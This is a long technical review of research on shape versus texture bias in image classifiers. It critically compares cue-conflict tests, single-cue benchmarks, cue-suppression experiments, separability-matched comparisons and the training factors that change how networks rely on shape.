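Even with perfect stimuli, shape bias would be hard to interpret because it is a ratio. Kim and colleagues give the example of a network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures. Its shape bias is 8 / 10, or 0.8. A network that identifies 80% of shapes and 20% of textures also has a shape bias of 0.8 (80 / 100), although it recognises both ten times as often. Shape bias can also rise just because a network gets worse at recognising textures.

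When Kim and colleagues stored ResNet weights at lower and lower numerical precision, shape bias on the conflict images rose while ImageNet accuracy fell. Rounding the weights is unlikely to have added any information about shape to the network.

They also object to limiting a network to a few categories. If its first three answers are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog" and rabbits are not among the options, the test records "cat", although the network ranked "rabbit" first. The limit makes sense because people had the same 16 options, but it hides how poorly networks recognise these images. With all ImageNet labels available, convolutional networks identified the shape in only 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%.

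With the restricted labels, Kim and colleagues report averages of 20% for shape and 30% for texture, which imply a shape bias of about 0.4. This is difficult to reconcile with the rest of their results, since 13 of the 14 convolutional networks they list individually score below 0.3 under the same restriction. The averages for the full set of labels imply a shape bias of 0.16, which fits the other results.

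People also found the images difficult. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name the shape and the texture in a sample of the conflict images. Their answers were correct 78% of the time for shape and 42% for texture. Agreement between participants, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. Part of the human preference for shape may therefore come from textures that people couldn't identify. The opposite problem occurs with a keyboard covered in elephant skin, where the texture hides the keyboard.

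### Testing each cue alone

Kim and colleagues' replacement, REFINED-BIAS, shows one cue at a time. The shape images are white contours on a black background, taken from photographs after blurring away the surface detail inside the object. The texture images are patches cut from the object's interior and rearranged, which removes its outline. The 6,000 images cover 20 categories. The shape images come from ten categories with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and the texture images come from the other ten, which have distinctive surfaces, such as strawberries and brain coral.

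These images are much easier to recognise than the old ones. Convolutional networks choosing among all ImageNet labels identified 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures. In a separate study, 66 people identified shapes with 99% accuracy and textures with 87%, with kappas of 0.98 and 0.80. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the new categories were chosen to be distinctive and each image needed only one label.

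Kim and colleagues score the two cues separately. For each image they find the rank $r_i$ of the correct label in the network's list of answers, then average the reciprocals over the $N$ images of one kind:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

A correct answer scores 1 if it is ranked first, 0.5 if second and 0.01 if hundredth. The table compares these sensitivities with shape bias on the old images. All figures use the full set of ImageNet labels.

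| Network | Shape bias, old images | Shape sensitivity, new images | Texture sensitivity, new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9 pixels | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| VGG-16 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
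| CMT-B (transformer with convolutions) | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.62 |

The BagNet result suggests that the new images separate shape from texture well. A network with a 9-pixel receptive field recognises the textures better than ResNet-50 does, but it recognises almost none of the shapes.

The two ResNet-50s show why the ratio can mislead. The adversarially trained one has by far the highest shape bias in the table, yet it is worse than the ordinary one at recognising shape when it is the only cue. Its ratio seems to be high because texture influences it less when both cues are present, which might still be useful. Similarly, Swin-B has a lower shape bias than ViT-B but recognises both shapes and textures better.

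Kim and colleagues validate their benchmark partly by checking that it gives the results they expect: shape-focused training raises the preference for shape, and adversarial training leaves it unchanged. This is somewhat circular, since a benchmark should help determine whether adversarial training changes how networks use shape. The BagNet result is more convincing because the network's design limits the image information it can use.

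The REFINED-BIAS scores are best read as measures of how well a network can use each cue alone, so they don't replace the conflict test used by Geirhos and colleagues. A network that recognises an hourglass from its contours and a strawberry from its surface could still choose either label for an hourglass covered in strawberry skin. The balance between shape and texture sensitivity also depends on which categories supply each cue. When the categories were less distinctive, networks with shape-focused training no longer showed a significant preference for shape.

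### Shape bias in newer networks

On the original conflict images, most vision networks still prefer texture. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) report a typical shape bias of 0.2 to 0.4 for these networks, compared with about 0.96 for adults and 0.88 for children aged four to six. The transformers that Kim and colleagues trained or tested on ImageNet labels mostly fall within this range, from 0.21 for Swin-S to 0.34 for ViT-B. They score higher than many of the convolutional networks, but they were also trained with more elaborate image alterations, so the difference can't be attributed to attention alone.

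Models trained on images with captions seem to be closer to an even split. Kim and colleagues tested three OpenCLIP transformers with a linear classifier fitted to their features. On the old images, two of the three did not differ significantly from a shape bias of 0.5, and the third leaned towards shape. This doesn't establish that the two are exactly neutral, but they don't fit the description of ImageNet networks from 2018. Three DINOv2 classifiers, which were not trained on captions, also leaned towards shape. On the new single-cue images, all six models scored significantly higher for shape than for texture.

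Language can have a similar effect in smaller models. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) used its own conflict images, made from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Standard networks mostly chose texture, while networks trained with language guidance chose shape markedly more often. This supports the direction of the effect, but the scores can't be compared with those from the other studies because the images differ.

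Lu and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on images whose sharpness, contrast and colour improved during training, roughly as a child's vision does. With a dataset of 280,000 images, its shape bias reached 0.94, compared with 0.32 for normal training. This was the highest of any network they tested on the original conflict images, including transformers and large vision-language models. That version was less accurate on ordinary images, but another that kept normal accuracy reached a shape bias of 0.73.

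The clearest individual figures for the large vision-language models come from IllusionBench, whose images arrange the elements of a scene into an abstract shape. It measures how often a model's answer matches the hidden shape, so its scores are not shape-bias values. Lu and colleagues report 21.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 15.2% for GPT-4o and 12.5% for Llama 4 Scout, even though these models were prompted to look for a shape. The standard ResNet-50 scored 8.7%, and the best version of the developmentally trained one scored 36.2%. The three large models date from 2024 and 2025, so these figures may not hold for their successors.

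IllusionBench also shows that a network can have a strong shape bias yet make little use of global shape. ResNet-50 trained on stylised images scores well on the conflict images, but it identified only 14.3% of the hidden shapes, and its internal representations grouped the pictures mainly by scene. Lu and colleagues conclude that such networks still lack genuine configural processing. This agrees with the anagram results, in which stylised training made little difference.

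### Preference under conflict and reliance on ordinary photographs

Cue-conflict images can show whether shape or texture dominates a network's answer when the two disagree, but only for those images and at those cue strengths. The ImageNet networks of 2018 usually followed texture, or at least the local structure that style transfer carries over with it. This is direct evidence against the strongest form of Claim 3, because a network that based its decision on an assembled shape would not classify a cat with elephant texture as an elephant.

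Networks that favour texture over shape when the two conflict may not need texture to recognise an ordinary cat. Suppose a network adds 5 units of evidence for the class that matches the texture and 3 for the class that matches the shape, then picks the class with the highest total. It would choose the texture class on every conflict image, so its shape bias would be zero. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, both cues support "cat", which gets 8 units. Removing the texture would leave "cat" with 3 units and every other class with none, so the network would still choose "cat", and its accuracy without texture would be perfect.

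Burgert and colleagues distinguish the cue a network follows when cues conflict from the cues it relies on in natural images, and they measure reliance by suppressing one cue at a time. Cats in ordinary photographs have both the fur and the shape of cats, so a conflict test uses combinations of cues that almost never appear in training.

Shape bias also poorly predicts whether a network relies on the object rather than the background. Across the 86 networks Doshi and colleagues studied, its correlation with a measure of this reliance was 0.32, compared with 0.76 for the anagram score. A network could classify the elephant-skinned cat as a cat and still depend on the sofa in the background to recognize a cat in an ordinary photograph.

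## How accuracy falls when shape or texture is removed

Burgert and colleagues tested which cues a classifier needs in ordinary photographs by removing one cue at a time and measuring the remaining accuracy. By this measure, a standard ResNet-50 depends much less on texture than the cue-conflict results suggest. A 2026 reply reaches the opposite conclusion with a similar experiment, and much of the disagreement seems to come from how each group removes shape.

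### Removing one cue from a photograph

Burgert and colleagues remove shape by patch shuffle, which cuts the image into a grid of squares and rearranges them at random. They say that a 3-by-3 grid, which gives squares about 75 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image, suppresses global shape, and that a 6-by-6 grid, with squares about 37 pixels wide, suppresses local shape.

A bilateral filter removes texture by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, with more weight given to those of a similar colour. Where a brown dog stands against green grass, pixels on the far side of the boundary count for less, so the outline stays fairly sharp while the fur and grass blur. Converting an image to greyscale removes its colour.

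The score is the share of the original accuracy that survives:

$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{suppressed}}}{A_{\text{original}}}$$

A network that classifies 95% of the original photographs correctly and 76% of the filtered ones has a relative accuracy of 0.80.

The test set has 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 everyday categories. Twenty people classified them under nearly the same timing as in the cue-conflict study. Each person saw only one version of any photograph, because having seen the intact version would make the shuffled one easier to classify. Participants could click "not clear" instead of choosing a category. For the networks, Burgert and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes within a category and counted an answer as correct only if the total exceeded 0.5.

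### What networks and people lose

The table gives relative accuracy for people and for some of the networks.

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (convolutional) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
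| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| MobileNetV3 (convolutional) | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| ViT (transformer) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| DeiT (transformer) | 94% | 73% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP ViT (transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 loses about a fifth of its accuracy when texture is removed and nearly three-quarters when images are cut into pieces 37 pixels wide. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. With the images cut up, the standard ResNet-50 keeps 28% of its accuracy and a ResNet-50 with newer training keeps 62%. The two have the same architecture, so the improvement must come from training. Newer training does not guarantee this improvement, since EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 also had elaborate training and still lose more than three-quarters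 of their accuracy.

People also lose the most accuracy when images are shuffled in small pieces, though much less than the standard ResNet-50 does. Read literally, this would suggest that ResNet-50 relies on local shape more than people do, which is odd for a network that rarely follows shape in conflict images. Low measured reliance on a cue can result from having several good cues, since a person who can recognise a dog from its outline, fur or nose loses little when one of them is removed. It can also result from ignoring the cue. A network that only counted local features would lose little accuracy when the pieces were shuffled, so CLIP's match with the human figure does not show that it recognises shuffled objects in the same way as people.

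The 0.5 rule also makes the networks look somewhat worse. When Burgert and colleagues instead accepted the highest-scoring category, the standard ResNet-50 kept 36% without local shape and ConvNeXtV2 kept 75%, almost the same as people. The order of the cues did not change.

### What the 6-by-6 grid destroys

A 37-pixel square covers about 3% of the image and is slightly larger than a 33-pixel BagNet patch. It can hold a dog's eye, a beak or part of a wheel, so patch shuffle preserves a good deal of local shape. Shuffling destroys the arrangement of these pieces and any contour or pattern that crosses a join. The extra loss of accuracy between the 3-by-3 and 6-by-6 grids therefore suggests that classifiers use structures roughly 37 to 75 pixels wide. These might be a dog's whole face, but they could also be the large patches on a giraffe, which most people would call texture.

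The result still counts against the claim that ResNet-50 uses only fine surface detail. A network that did so should perform nearly as well after the shuffle, since the fur inside each square is unchanged. BagNets' success shows that pieces of this size contain enough evidence for a network trained to use them. Evidently, either ResNet-50 relies on something larger, or something about the shuffled images interferes with its classification.

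The boundary lines between shuffled squares also lower accuracy. Burgert and colleagues copied these lines from a shuffled image onto the original, leaving the squares in place. On an 8-by-8 grid, the lines alone reduced the standard ResNet-50's accuracy to 54%, compared with 7% for the full shuffle. On a 4-by-4 grid, the figures were 81% and 55%. The lines therefore produce between two-fifths and half of the loss, although they also interrupt some of the object's contours. Burgert and colleagues are right that the lines don't explain the whole effect, but a loss of 72% overstates how much the network depends on shape.

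ConvNeXtV2 kept 91% with the lines of the 8-by-8 grid and 35% after the full shuffle, so its loss comes mostly from the rearrangement. The ResNet-50 with newer training did no better than the standard one with the lines (55%) but much better after the full shuffle (34%). Its training included pasting and erasing rectangles, and Burgert and colleagues warn that such training may simply adapt a network to images with blocks in them. But familiarity with sharp rectangular edges doesn't seem to be the main reason this ResNet-50 did better after the shuffle, at least at this grid size.

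Another difficulty is that the two operations remove different amounts of what they target. Burgert and colleagues checked the operations by comparing altered and original images on two simple scores. The texture score combines local variation in brightness with the share of fine detail, and the shape score measures how well the edges line up. The bilateral filter left 52% of the texture score, and patch shuffle on the 6-by-6 grid left 18% of the shape score. These percentages can't be compared directly because the scores measure different things, but the design doesn't ensure that the network lost as much texture as shape. The same problem affects a further test in which they removed two cues at once. Networks did best when only shape remained, worse with only texture and very badly with only colour, but the "shape only" images still contained a good deal of texture.

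The choice of photographs probably also made texture look less important. Burgert and colleagues picked mostly the images that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, and added others by hand for aeroplanes, knives and ovens. Images classified confidently are likely to have several strong cues, so the network can do without one. On the full ImageNet validation set, which has 1,000 classes, average relative accuracy per class was 62% without texture and 24% without local shape. Removing texture reduced accuracy nearly twice as much as it did on the selected images, while removing local shape reduced it by about the same amount. Part of the difference must come from the harder task, because telling dog breeds apart may depend on their coats.

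Even so, 88% of the ImageNet classes lost more accuracy from the shuffle than from the filter. The classes least affected by the shuffle included corn, guacamole, stone walls, spider's webs and zebras. Most of these have a repeating pattern, so the test responds to texture where expected. Alligators, stingrays and bath towels were among the classes that depended most on texture.

### Satellite and medical images

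Cue-conflict images need objects with recognisable outlines, so the test is hard to apply to a satellite photograph of farmland. The project began as an attempt to compare models of everyday photos with models of satellite images, according to *New Study Challenges Long-Held Assumption About How AI “Sees” Images*, an article from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where three of the four researchers work.

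Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five datasets from each of three domains. Because the number of classes varies, they adjusted the score for guessing:

$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{suppressed}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

With ten classes, for example, guessing gives 10%, so a fall from 90% to 50% leaves a relative accuracy of 0.5.

On everyday photographs, shuffling patches lowered the networks' accuracy most, while removing texture or colour had little effect. On satellite and aerial images, removing texture lowered accuracy substantially in all five datasets. Removing colour also lowered it, and shuffling patches had less effect than on everyday photographs. This makes sense for classes such as fields and residential areas, which have a characteristic surface but no fixed outline.

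The medical datasets varied more. Most networks lost a lot of accuracy without colour, which can be diagnostic in stained tissue or skin lesions. The exception was the network for chest X-rays, which are already grey. Texture mattered moderately for tissue and blood cells but little for retinas and skin. The retina result deserves less weight because that network was right only 58% of the time on unaltered images, and the adjustment for chance magnifies small changes in accuracy.

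The comparison between domains is imperfect, partly because the main networks for everyday photographs started from ImageNet training, while the satellite and medical ones started from scratch. Networks for everyday photographs depended more on texture and colour when Burgert and colleagues trained them from scratch. ImageNet training made the satellite networks less sensitive to the loss of texture and colour, in some cases by as much as 20%. One of the five satellite datasets also used training images 600 pixels wide. If its tests used the same size, a 6-by-6 grid would leave pieces 100 pixels wide, which disrupt the image less than pieces 37 pixels wide.

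These problems affect the size of the differences more than their direction. The satellite networks remained sensitive to texture after ImageNet training, and Gaussian blur gave much the same results as the bilateral filter. A ResNet-50 can therefore learn to rely heavily on texture or fairly little, depending on its training images and classes.

### Matching the amount of damage

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that a fall in accuracy reflects both how much the network relies on a cue and how much useful information the operation destroyed. They also show that the earlier shape score is a poor guide to how much useful information was destroyed. Shifting an image of a dog sideways by five pixels reduces that score substantially, even though the dog is still easy to recognize.

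Jiang and colleagues' alternative, the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI), estimates how much harder an operation makes it to tell the categories apart. They describe each image by its wavelet features, which record the strength of light-dark and colour variation at different scales and places. They compress these features and apply linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate the categories relative to the spread within each one. They fit the resulting space to the unaltered images, then place the altered images in it.

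Let $\mathbf{z}_i$ be the position of image $i$, $\boldsymbol{\mu}_k$ the average position of the $n_k$ images in category $k$, and $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ the average over all images. Separability is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them:

$$J = \frac{\sum_k n_k \lVert \boldsymbol{\mu}_k - \boldsymbol{\mu} \rVert^2}{\sum_k \sum_{i \in k} \lVert \mathbf{z}_i - \boldsymbol{\mu}_k \rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

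The constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. $J$ is large when the dogs cluster tightly and lie far from the cars. The index compares its value for the altered images, $J_{\text{cond}}$, with its value for the originals, $J_{\text{clean}}$:

$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{cond}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

If an operation reduces $J$ from 4 to 1, the SDI is 0.75. An operation that leaves the categories equally separable has an SDI of zero.

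Jiang and colleagues rebuilt the 800-image test set using the same procedure and applied two operations at many strengths. They used Gaussian blur to suppress texture. To disrupt shape, they replaced patch shuffle with grid distortion, which warps the image smoothly, because patch shuffle creates artificial edges and can mix the object with its background. They then compared accuracy under blur and distortion at strengths with similar SDI values.

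All five convolutional networks (ResNet-50, ConvNeXt, EfficientNet, InceptionV3 and MobileNetV4) lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion wherever the two SDI ranges overlapped. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, though they limit the claim to the operations, models, images and features they used.

### Whether the index makes the comparison fair

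The reversal may come more from the new shape operation than from the index. Four of the five convolutional networks already lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion at one representative strength of each, chosen without matching SDI. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under distortion. The exception was EfficientNet, which kept 75% under blur and 73% under distortion.

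Grid distortion and patch shuffle damage shape in different ways. Distortion bends a dog's legs but leaves them attached to its body and keeps its outline continuous. By the earlier shape score, the representative distortion is more destructive, leaving about 12% of the score compared with 18% for the 6-by-6 shuffle. Yet ResNet-50 kept 72% of its accuracy under distortion and only 28% under the shuffle. The two studies used different copies of the network and may have scored answers differently, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The gap supports Jiang and colleagues' criticism of the shape score. The difference between the two manipulations also means that they did not repeat the test behind the earlier conclusion, which would require placing patch shuffle itself on the SDI scale.

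SDI has a weakness that could favour Jiang and colleagues' result. Its wavelet features record how strongly the image varies at particular places, so moving an ear changes them even if the ear looks the same. If distortion raises SDI partly by moving things around, then at a given SDI it has removed less of the information a network uses than blur has. Networks would then lose less accuracy from distortion even if they relied equally on shape and texture. SDI may therefore share some of the sensitivity to alignment that Jiang and colleagues criticise in the older score. Shifting an image by five pixels and measuring SDI would be a good test.

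The separability of the original images may also be inflated. Jiang and colleagues fitted a space with up to 512 compressed dimensions to only 800 images and measured $J_{\text{clean}}$ on those same images. Some of the directions that separate these images could do so only by chance, and almost any alteration would then reduce $J$. They report broadly consistent trends with three other measures of separation, but if those measures use the same wavelet features, they would share these problems.

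Human accuracy could also be used to compare how difficult the tasks are, as Kim and colleagues did for the shape and texture tasks in their benchmark. In Burgert and colleagues' data, dividing ResNet-50's relative accuracy by the human figure gives 0.81 without texture, 0.86 without global shape and 0.36 without local shape. By this measure, removing local shape is still by far the most damaging, and texture matters slightly more than global shape. The calculation is rough, since the grid lines may affect ResNet-50 more than they affect people, but it suggests that the unequal strength of the operations is not the only reason for the original result.

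As of early October 2026, Burgert and colleagues do not appear to have published an answer, and no other group seems to have repeated the comparison at matched SDI.

### Transformers and brain responses

The two studies agree more closely about transformers. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, five transformers generally kept more accuracy than the convolutional networks. At the representative settings, the transformers averaged 84% under both blur and distortion, while the convolutional networks averaged 68% under blur and 72% under distortion. Across SDI values, the transformers' advantage under blur grew as the damage increased. Under distortion, the two families were similar until the damage became severe.

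This doesn't establish that attention is responsible for the transformers' advantage. One of the transformers, trained on ImageNet, kept 73% under blur, slightly less than EfficientNet. Burgert and colleagues found that a ViT and a ResNet-50 with newer training lost similar amounts from every operation. Jiang and colleagues themselves note that this advantage can depend strongly on how the networks are trained.

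They also tested whether the difference appears in features that predict brain activity. They used the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains eight people's fMRI responses to thousands of photographs. For each person and each point on the cortex, they fitted a linear model that predicts the response to an unaltered photograph from a network's features. They then kept the model fixed, gave the network a blurred or distorted version of a new photograph, and measured how much worse the prediction became. Both blurring and distortion worsened the predictions less for the transformers than for the convolutional networks.

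The participants never saw the blurred or distorted images, so the experiment tests how stable the networks' features are. A network whose features didn't change would get a perfect result, even if a person's visual cortex responded quite differently to the altered images than to the originals. The experiment also used the unmatched settings, so it can't show whether texture or shape matters more to the features that predict brain activity.

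### The same local information under two names

Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, also used patch shuffle, but they call what survives inside each square "local texture". They trained a network on ImageNet photographs with guidance from a second network that had learned from an event camera, a sensor that records only changes in brightness and so responds strongly to edges. In one comparison on a 4-by-4 grid, the guided network kept 53% of its accuracy, compared with 71% for an ordinary network. Kihara and colleagues interpret the guided network's larger fall as a sign that it depends on shape that extends across the squares, and treat the ordinary network as dependent on texture. Burgert and colleagues would call much of what a 56-pixel square contains local shape.

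Kihara and colleagues also tested a network trained partly on stylised images. Its shape bias on conflict images was 0.43, compared with 0.21 for the ordinary network, but the two lost similar amounts of accuracy when the squares of each image were shuffled. The network trained on stylised images therefore favoured shape more often when it conflicted with texture, without relying on shape much more, at least as measured by patch shuffle.

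A second reply, Kayyam's *CNNs Don't See Shape* (2026), argues that removing a cue always leaves some of it behind. Kayyam tested both methods on tiny artificial images in which squares always had stripes and circles always had dots. Networks did better with texture alone than with shape alone, and they followed texture when squares had dots and circles had stripes. The accompanying paper, *Position*, attributes this preference to architecture and says that apparent evidence for shape usually reflects local fragments.

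The architectural explanation is hard to reconcile with Kayyam's own results. The advantage for texture also appeared in a fully connected network, which has no local filters, so convolution can't be the only cause. Texture filled the texture-only images from edge to edge, which may have made that cue stronger than it was in training. Results from two artificial classes are also weak evidence about which cues a network needs to recognise dogs in photographs. Kayyam's point about local fragments is sounder, and it fits the patch-shuffle results.

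All sides can accept that ordinary ImageNet networks depend strongly on local information. ResNet-50 keeps most of its accuracy when an image is cut into nine large pieces and shuffled, loses about a third when blur removes fine detail, and loses most of it when the shuffled pieces are only 37 pixels wide. The loss from blur may not come from losing texture, because blur also softens small contours such as the rim of an eye. Burgert and colleagues have good evidence that fine texture alone can't explain how ResNet-50 classifies ordinary photographs. Their title, which says that these networks "are not biased towards texture", goes further than that evidence, because a network that needs a dog's whole face in a photograph can still classify by texture, such as elephant skin, when shape and texture disagree.

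## Which features of training produce texture preference

Copies of ResNet-50 trained in different ways can classify the same cue-conflict images very differently, so architecture alone doesn't determine whether a network relies on shape or texture. Researchers have changed one part of training at a time, such as the method of cropping photographs, and measured the effect on shape bias.

### Whether networks find shape harder to learn

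If convolution made shape hard to learn, a network trained to classify shapes should need more images than one trained to classify textures, or end up less accurate. Hermann and colleagues tested this by training AlexNet and ResNet-50 directly on images with separate shape and texture labels. The clearest comparison used Navon figures, which are large letters made of small copies of another letter. A large H made of small Ts has the shape label "H" and the texture label "T". Both tasks have the same 26 classes and differ only in the scale of the letter to be classified. For the shape task, the test figures used three small letters absent from the training figures, so the networks could not rely on memorised combinations.

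Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet did so with fewer images and less training. A BagNet limited to 17-pixel patches did worse on the shape task than on the texture task, as it had with the cue-conflict images.

The Navon results are good evidence against a fixed architectural preference, because the same architectures favour texture after training on ImageNet. They are weaker evidence about what a network learns when shape and texture both predict the label. Only one of them did in each Navon task, whereas a dog's outline and fur both predict "dog" in ImageNet. When both cues predicted the label in Kayyam's artificial images, the networks relied on texture. Navon figures also look very little like photographs.

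### Random cropping

Each time an ImageNet training program uses a photograph, it usually crops a random rectangle covering 8% to 100% of the area and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. The program draws the area uniformly from that range, so about 46% of the crops cover less than half of the photograph. A crop may contain only a dog's flank and still be labeled "dog". Fur therefore predicts the label in most crops that contain any of the dog, while the outline is often incomplete.

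Hermann and colleagues tested whether random cropping contributes to texture preference by training four networks with random crops and again with a fixed centre crop. With centre crops, shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4% in ResNet-50, from 28.2% to 37.5% in AlexNet, from 11.2% to 15.8% in VGG-16 and from 23.1% to 27.9% in Inception-ResNet v2, a deeper convolutional network. ResNet-50 also chose the correct shape class for 16.3% of the conflict images, up from 11.7%, so its higher shape bias doesn't come only from getting worse at texture.

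Two further results fit the proposed mechanism. Raising the minimum crop area in steps from 8% to 64% increased shape bias. In networks trained on centre crops, erasing a random square from some training images lowered shape bias from 25.2% to 20.3%, presumably because the square sometimes hid part of the outline.

Random crops provide many different versions of each photograph, and replacing them with centre crops lowered ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 70.7%. Random cropping explains only part of the texture preference, since all four networks still favoured texture without it.

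### Colour distortion, blur and noise

Most photographs in large datasets show well-lit scenes, so a network rarely has to recognise an object whose surface looks unusual. Hermann and colleagues made surface appearance a less reliable cue by altering about half of the training images. Adding noise had the largest effect of any single alteration, raising ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 30.7%, while rotating images by right angles had almost no effect.

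The effects added up when the alterations were combined. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it. "Stronger alteration" means altering images with a probability of 75% instead of 50%, and "longer training" means 270 passes through the images instead of 90.

| Training | Shape bias | Shape class chosen | Texture class chosen | ImageNet accuracy | Sketch accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
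| Random crops only | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| + crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| + stronger alteration | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| + longer training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

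The final network chooses shape more often than texture without training on stylised images. This is strong evidence that the training images matter more than convolution does. However, its shape preference of 62.2% is still far below the human figure of 95.9%, and it chose the correct shape class for only 38.3% of the images.

The first three changes almost doubled shape bias and lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than a point. Most of the drop in accuracy came from the larger crops and the later steps. Accuracy on sketches rose mainly with colour distortion and then levelled off, even as shape bias increased from 48.7% to 62.2%, so a higher shape bias did not always make the network better at recognising objects from line drawings.

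Higher learning rates, which make larger changes to the weights at each step, also produced more shape bias in a smaller experiment with 16 categories. Hermann and colleagues suggest that higher learning rates add randomness to training, much as noise in the images does.

### Training on stylised photographs

Geirhos and colleagues changed the images more drastically. They repainted every ImageNet photograph once, in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. A network first converts the photograph and the painting into feature maps. The program then gives each of the photograph's maps the same mean and standard deviation as the painting's:

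$$\hat{x} = \sigma_{\text{painting}}\,\frac{x - \mu_{\text{photo}}}{\sigma_{\text{photo}}} + \mu_{\text{painting}}$$

Suppose a feature map has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in the photograph, and mean 5 and standard deviation 3 in the painting. An activation of 4 in the photograph is 2 standard deviations above the mean, so it becomes 5 + 2 × 3 = 11. The same calculation applies at every position in the map, so strong responses stay where they were, which preserves the layout. A second network turns the altered maps back into an image. One dog may get watercolour washes and another thick brushstrokes, so texture no longer predicts the label.

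Tests with BagNets confirmed that the repainting had removed most of the useful local information. The top-5 accuracy of a BagNet with 9-pixel patches fell from 70.0% on ImageNet to 10.0% when it was trained and tested on the stylised version. ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 92.9% to 79.0%, and its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. The images used to measure shape bias were made with a different style-transfer method from the training images, so the network is less likely to have merely learned to ignore one method's artefacts.

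The stylised network also reached 82.6% top-5 accuracy on ordinary photographs, compared with 16.4% for an ordinary network tested on stylised images. Geirhos and colleagues take this as a sign that shape-based features generalise well. But their stylised networks started from ImageNet weights, so some of this accuracy could come from that earlier training.

### The training task and the architecture

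ImageNet has many dog breeds with similar outlines, so its labels may force a network to learn to distinguish coats. Hermann and colleagues tested this by training networks on tasks without class labels, freezing their convolutional layers and then training a classifier on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 trained to predict how far an image had been rotated had a shape bias of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for the supervised one. But it chose the correct shape class only slightly more often (14.2% compared with 13.5%). Its shape bias was higher mainly because it chose the correct texture class less often.

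SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar activations to two altered versions of the same photograph, produced a shape bias of 37.0%. A supervised network trained with the same alterations scored 40.4%, so the alterations seem to explain the increase better than SimCLR's training task does. These experiments can't rule out that the labels had an effect, because the final classifier was still trained on them.

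Architecture had smaller effects. Replacing the convolutions in ResNet-50 with local attention gave a shape bias of 20.2%, close to the 23.2% of the matching convolutional network. Three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system had shape biases of 14.9%, 20.3% and 36.7%, no higher overall than those of ordinary networks.

*Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (Sawada, Iwata and Okuda, 2026) describes a more recent attempt to change the architecture. With a dilation of 2, max pooling takes its nine values from every second position, so they span a 5-by-5 block instead of a 3-by-3 one. Sawada and colleagues made this change in an ImageNet-trained ResNeXt-50 (a relative of ResNet-50), then trained only the final layer on each of six small datasets. They also tested an existing network trained on ImageNet with dilated convolutions.

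| Dataset | Ordinary | Dilated max pooling | Dilated convolutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 54.5% | 53.6% | 57.6% |
| Silhouettes | 92.9% | 93.4% | 95.0% |
| Anime faces | 70.8% | 69.2% | 75.1% |
| Traffic signs | 84.7% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| Textures | 46.6% | 42.9% | 46.8% |
| Dog breeds | 71.5% | 58.7% | 45.0% |

Dilated pooling improved accuracy on only two datasets. Accuracy rose by 1.7 points on traffic signs (about 16 of 953 images) and by 0.5 points on silhouettes (about 7 of 1,400). Sawada and colleagues recommend the method for datasets that change little when a program smooths away fine detail. Four of the six datasets meet their proposed threshold, but dilated pooling lowered accuracy on two of those four.

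The evidence that dilated pooling induced a shape preference is indirect, because shape bias was not measured on cue-conflict images. The proposed explanation, that the network collects information from a wider area, is also doubtful. The standard ResNeXt-50 has a single max-pooling layer near the input, and dilating it widens later receptive fields by only 4 pixels. The dilation may instead disrupt the fine detail that the frozen filters learned to use, which would explain the large drop on dog breeds. Dilated convolutions gave clearer gains on shapes, but the network had to learn new weights for them.

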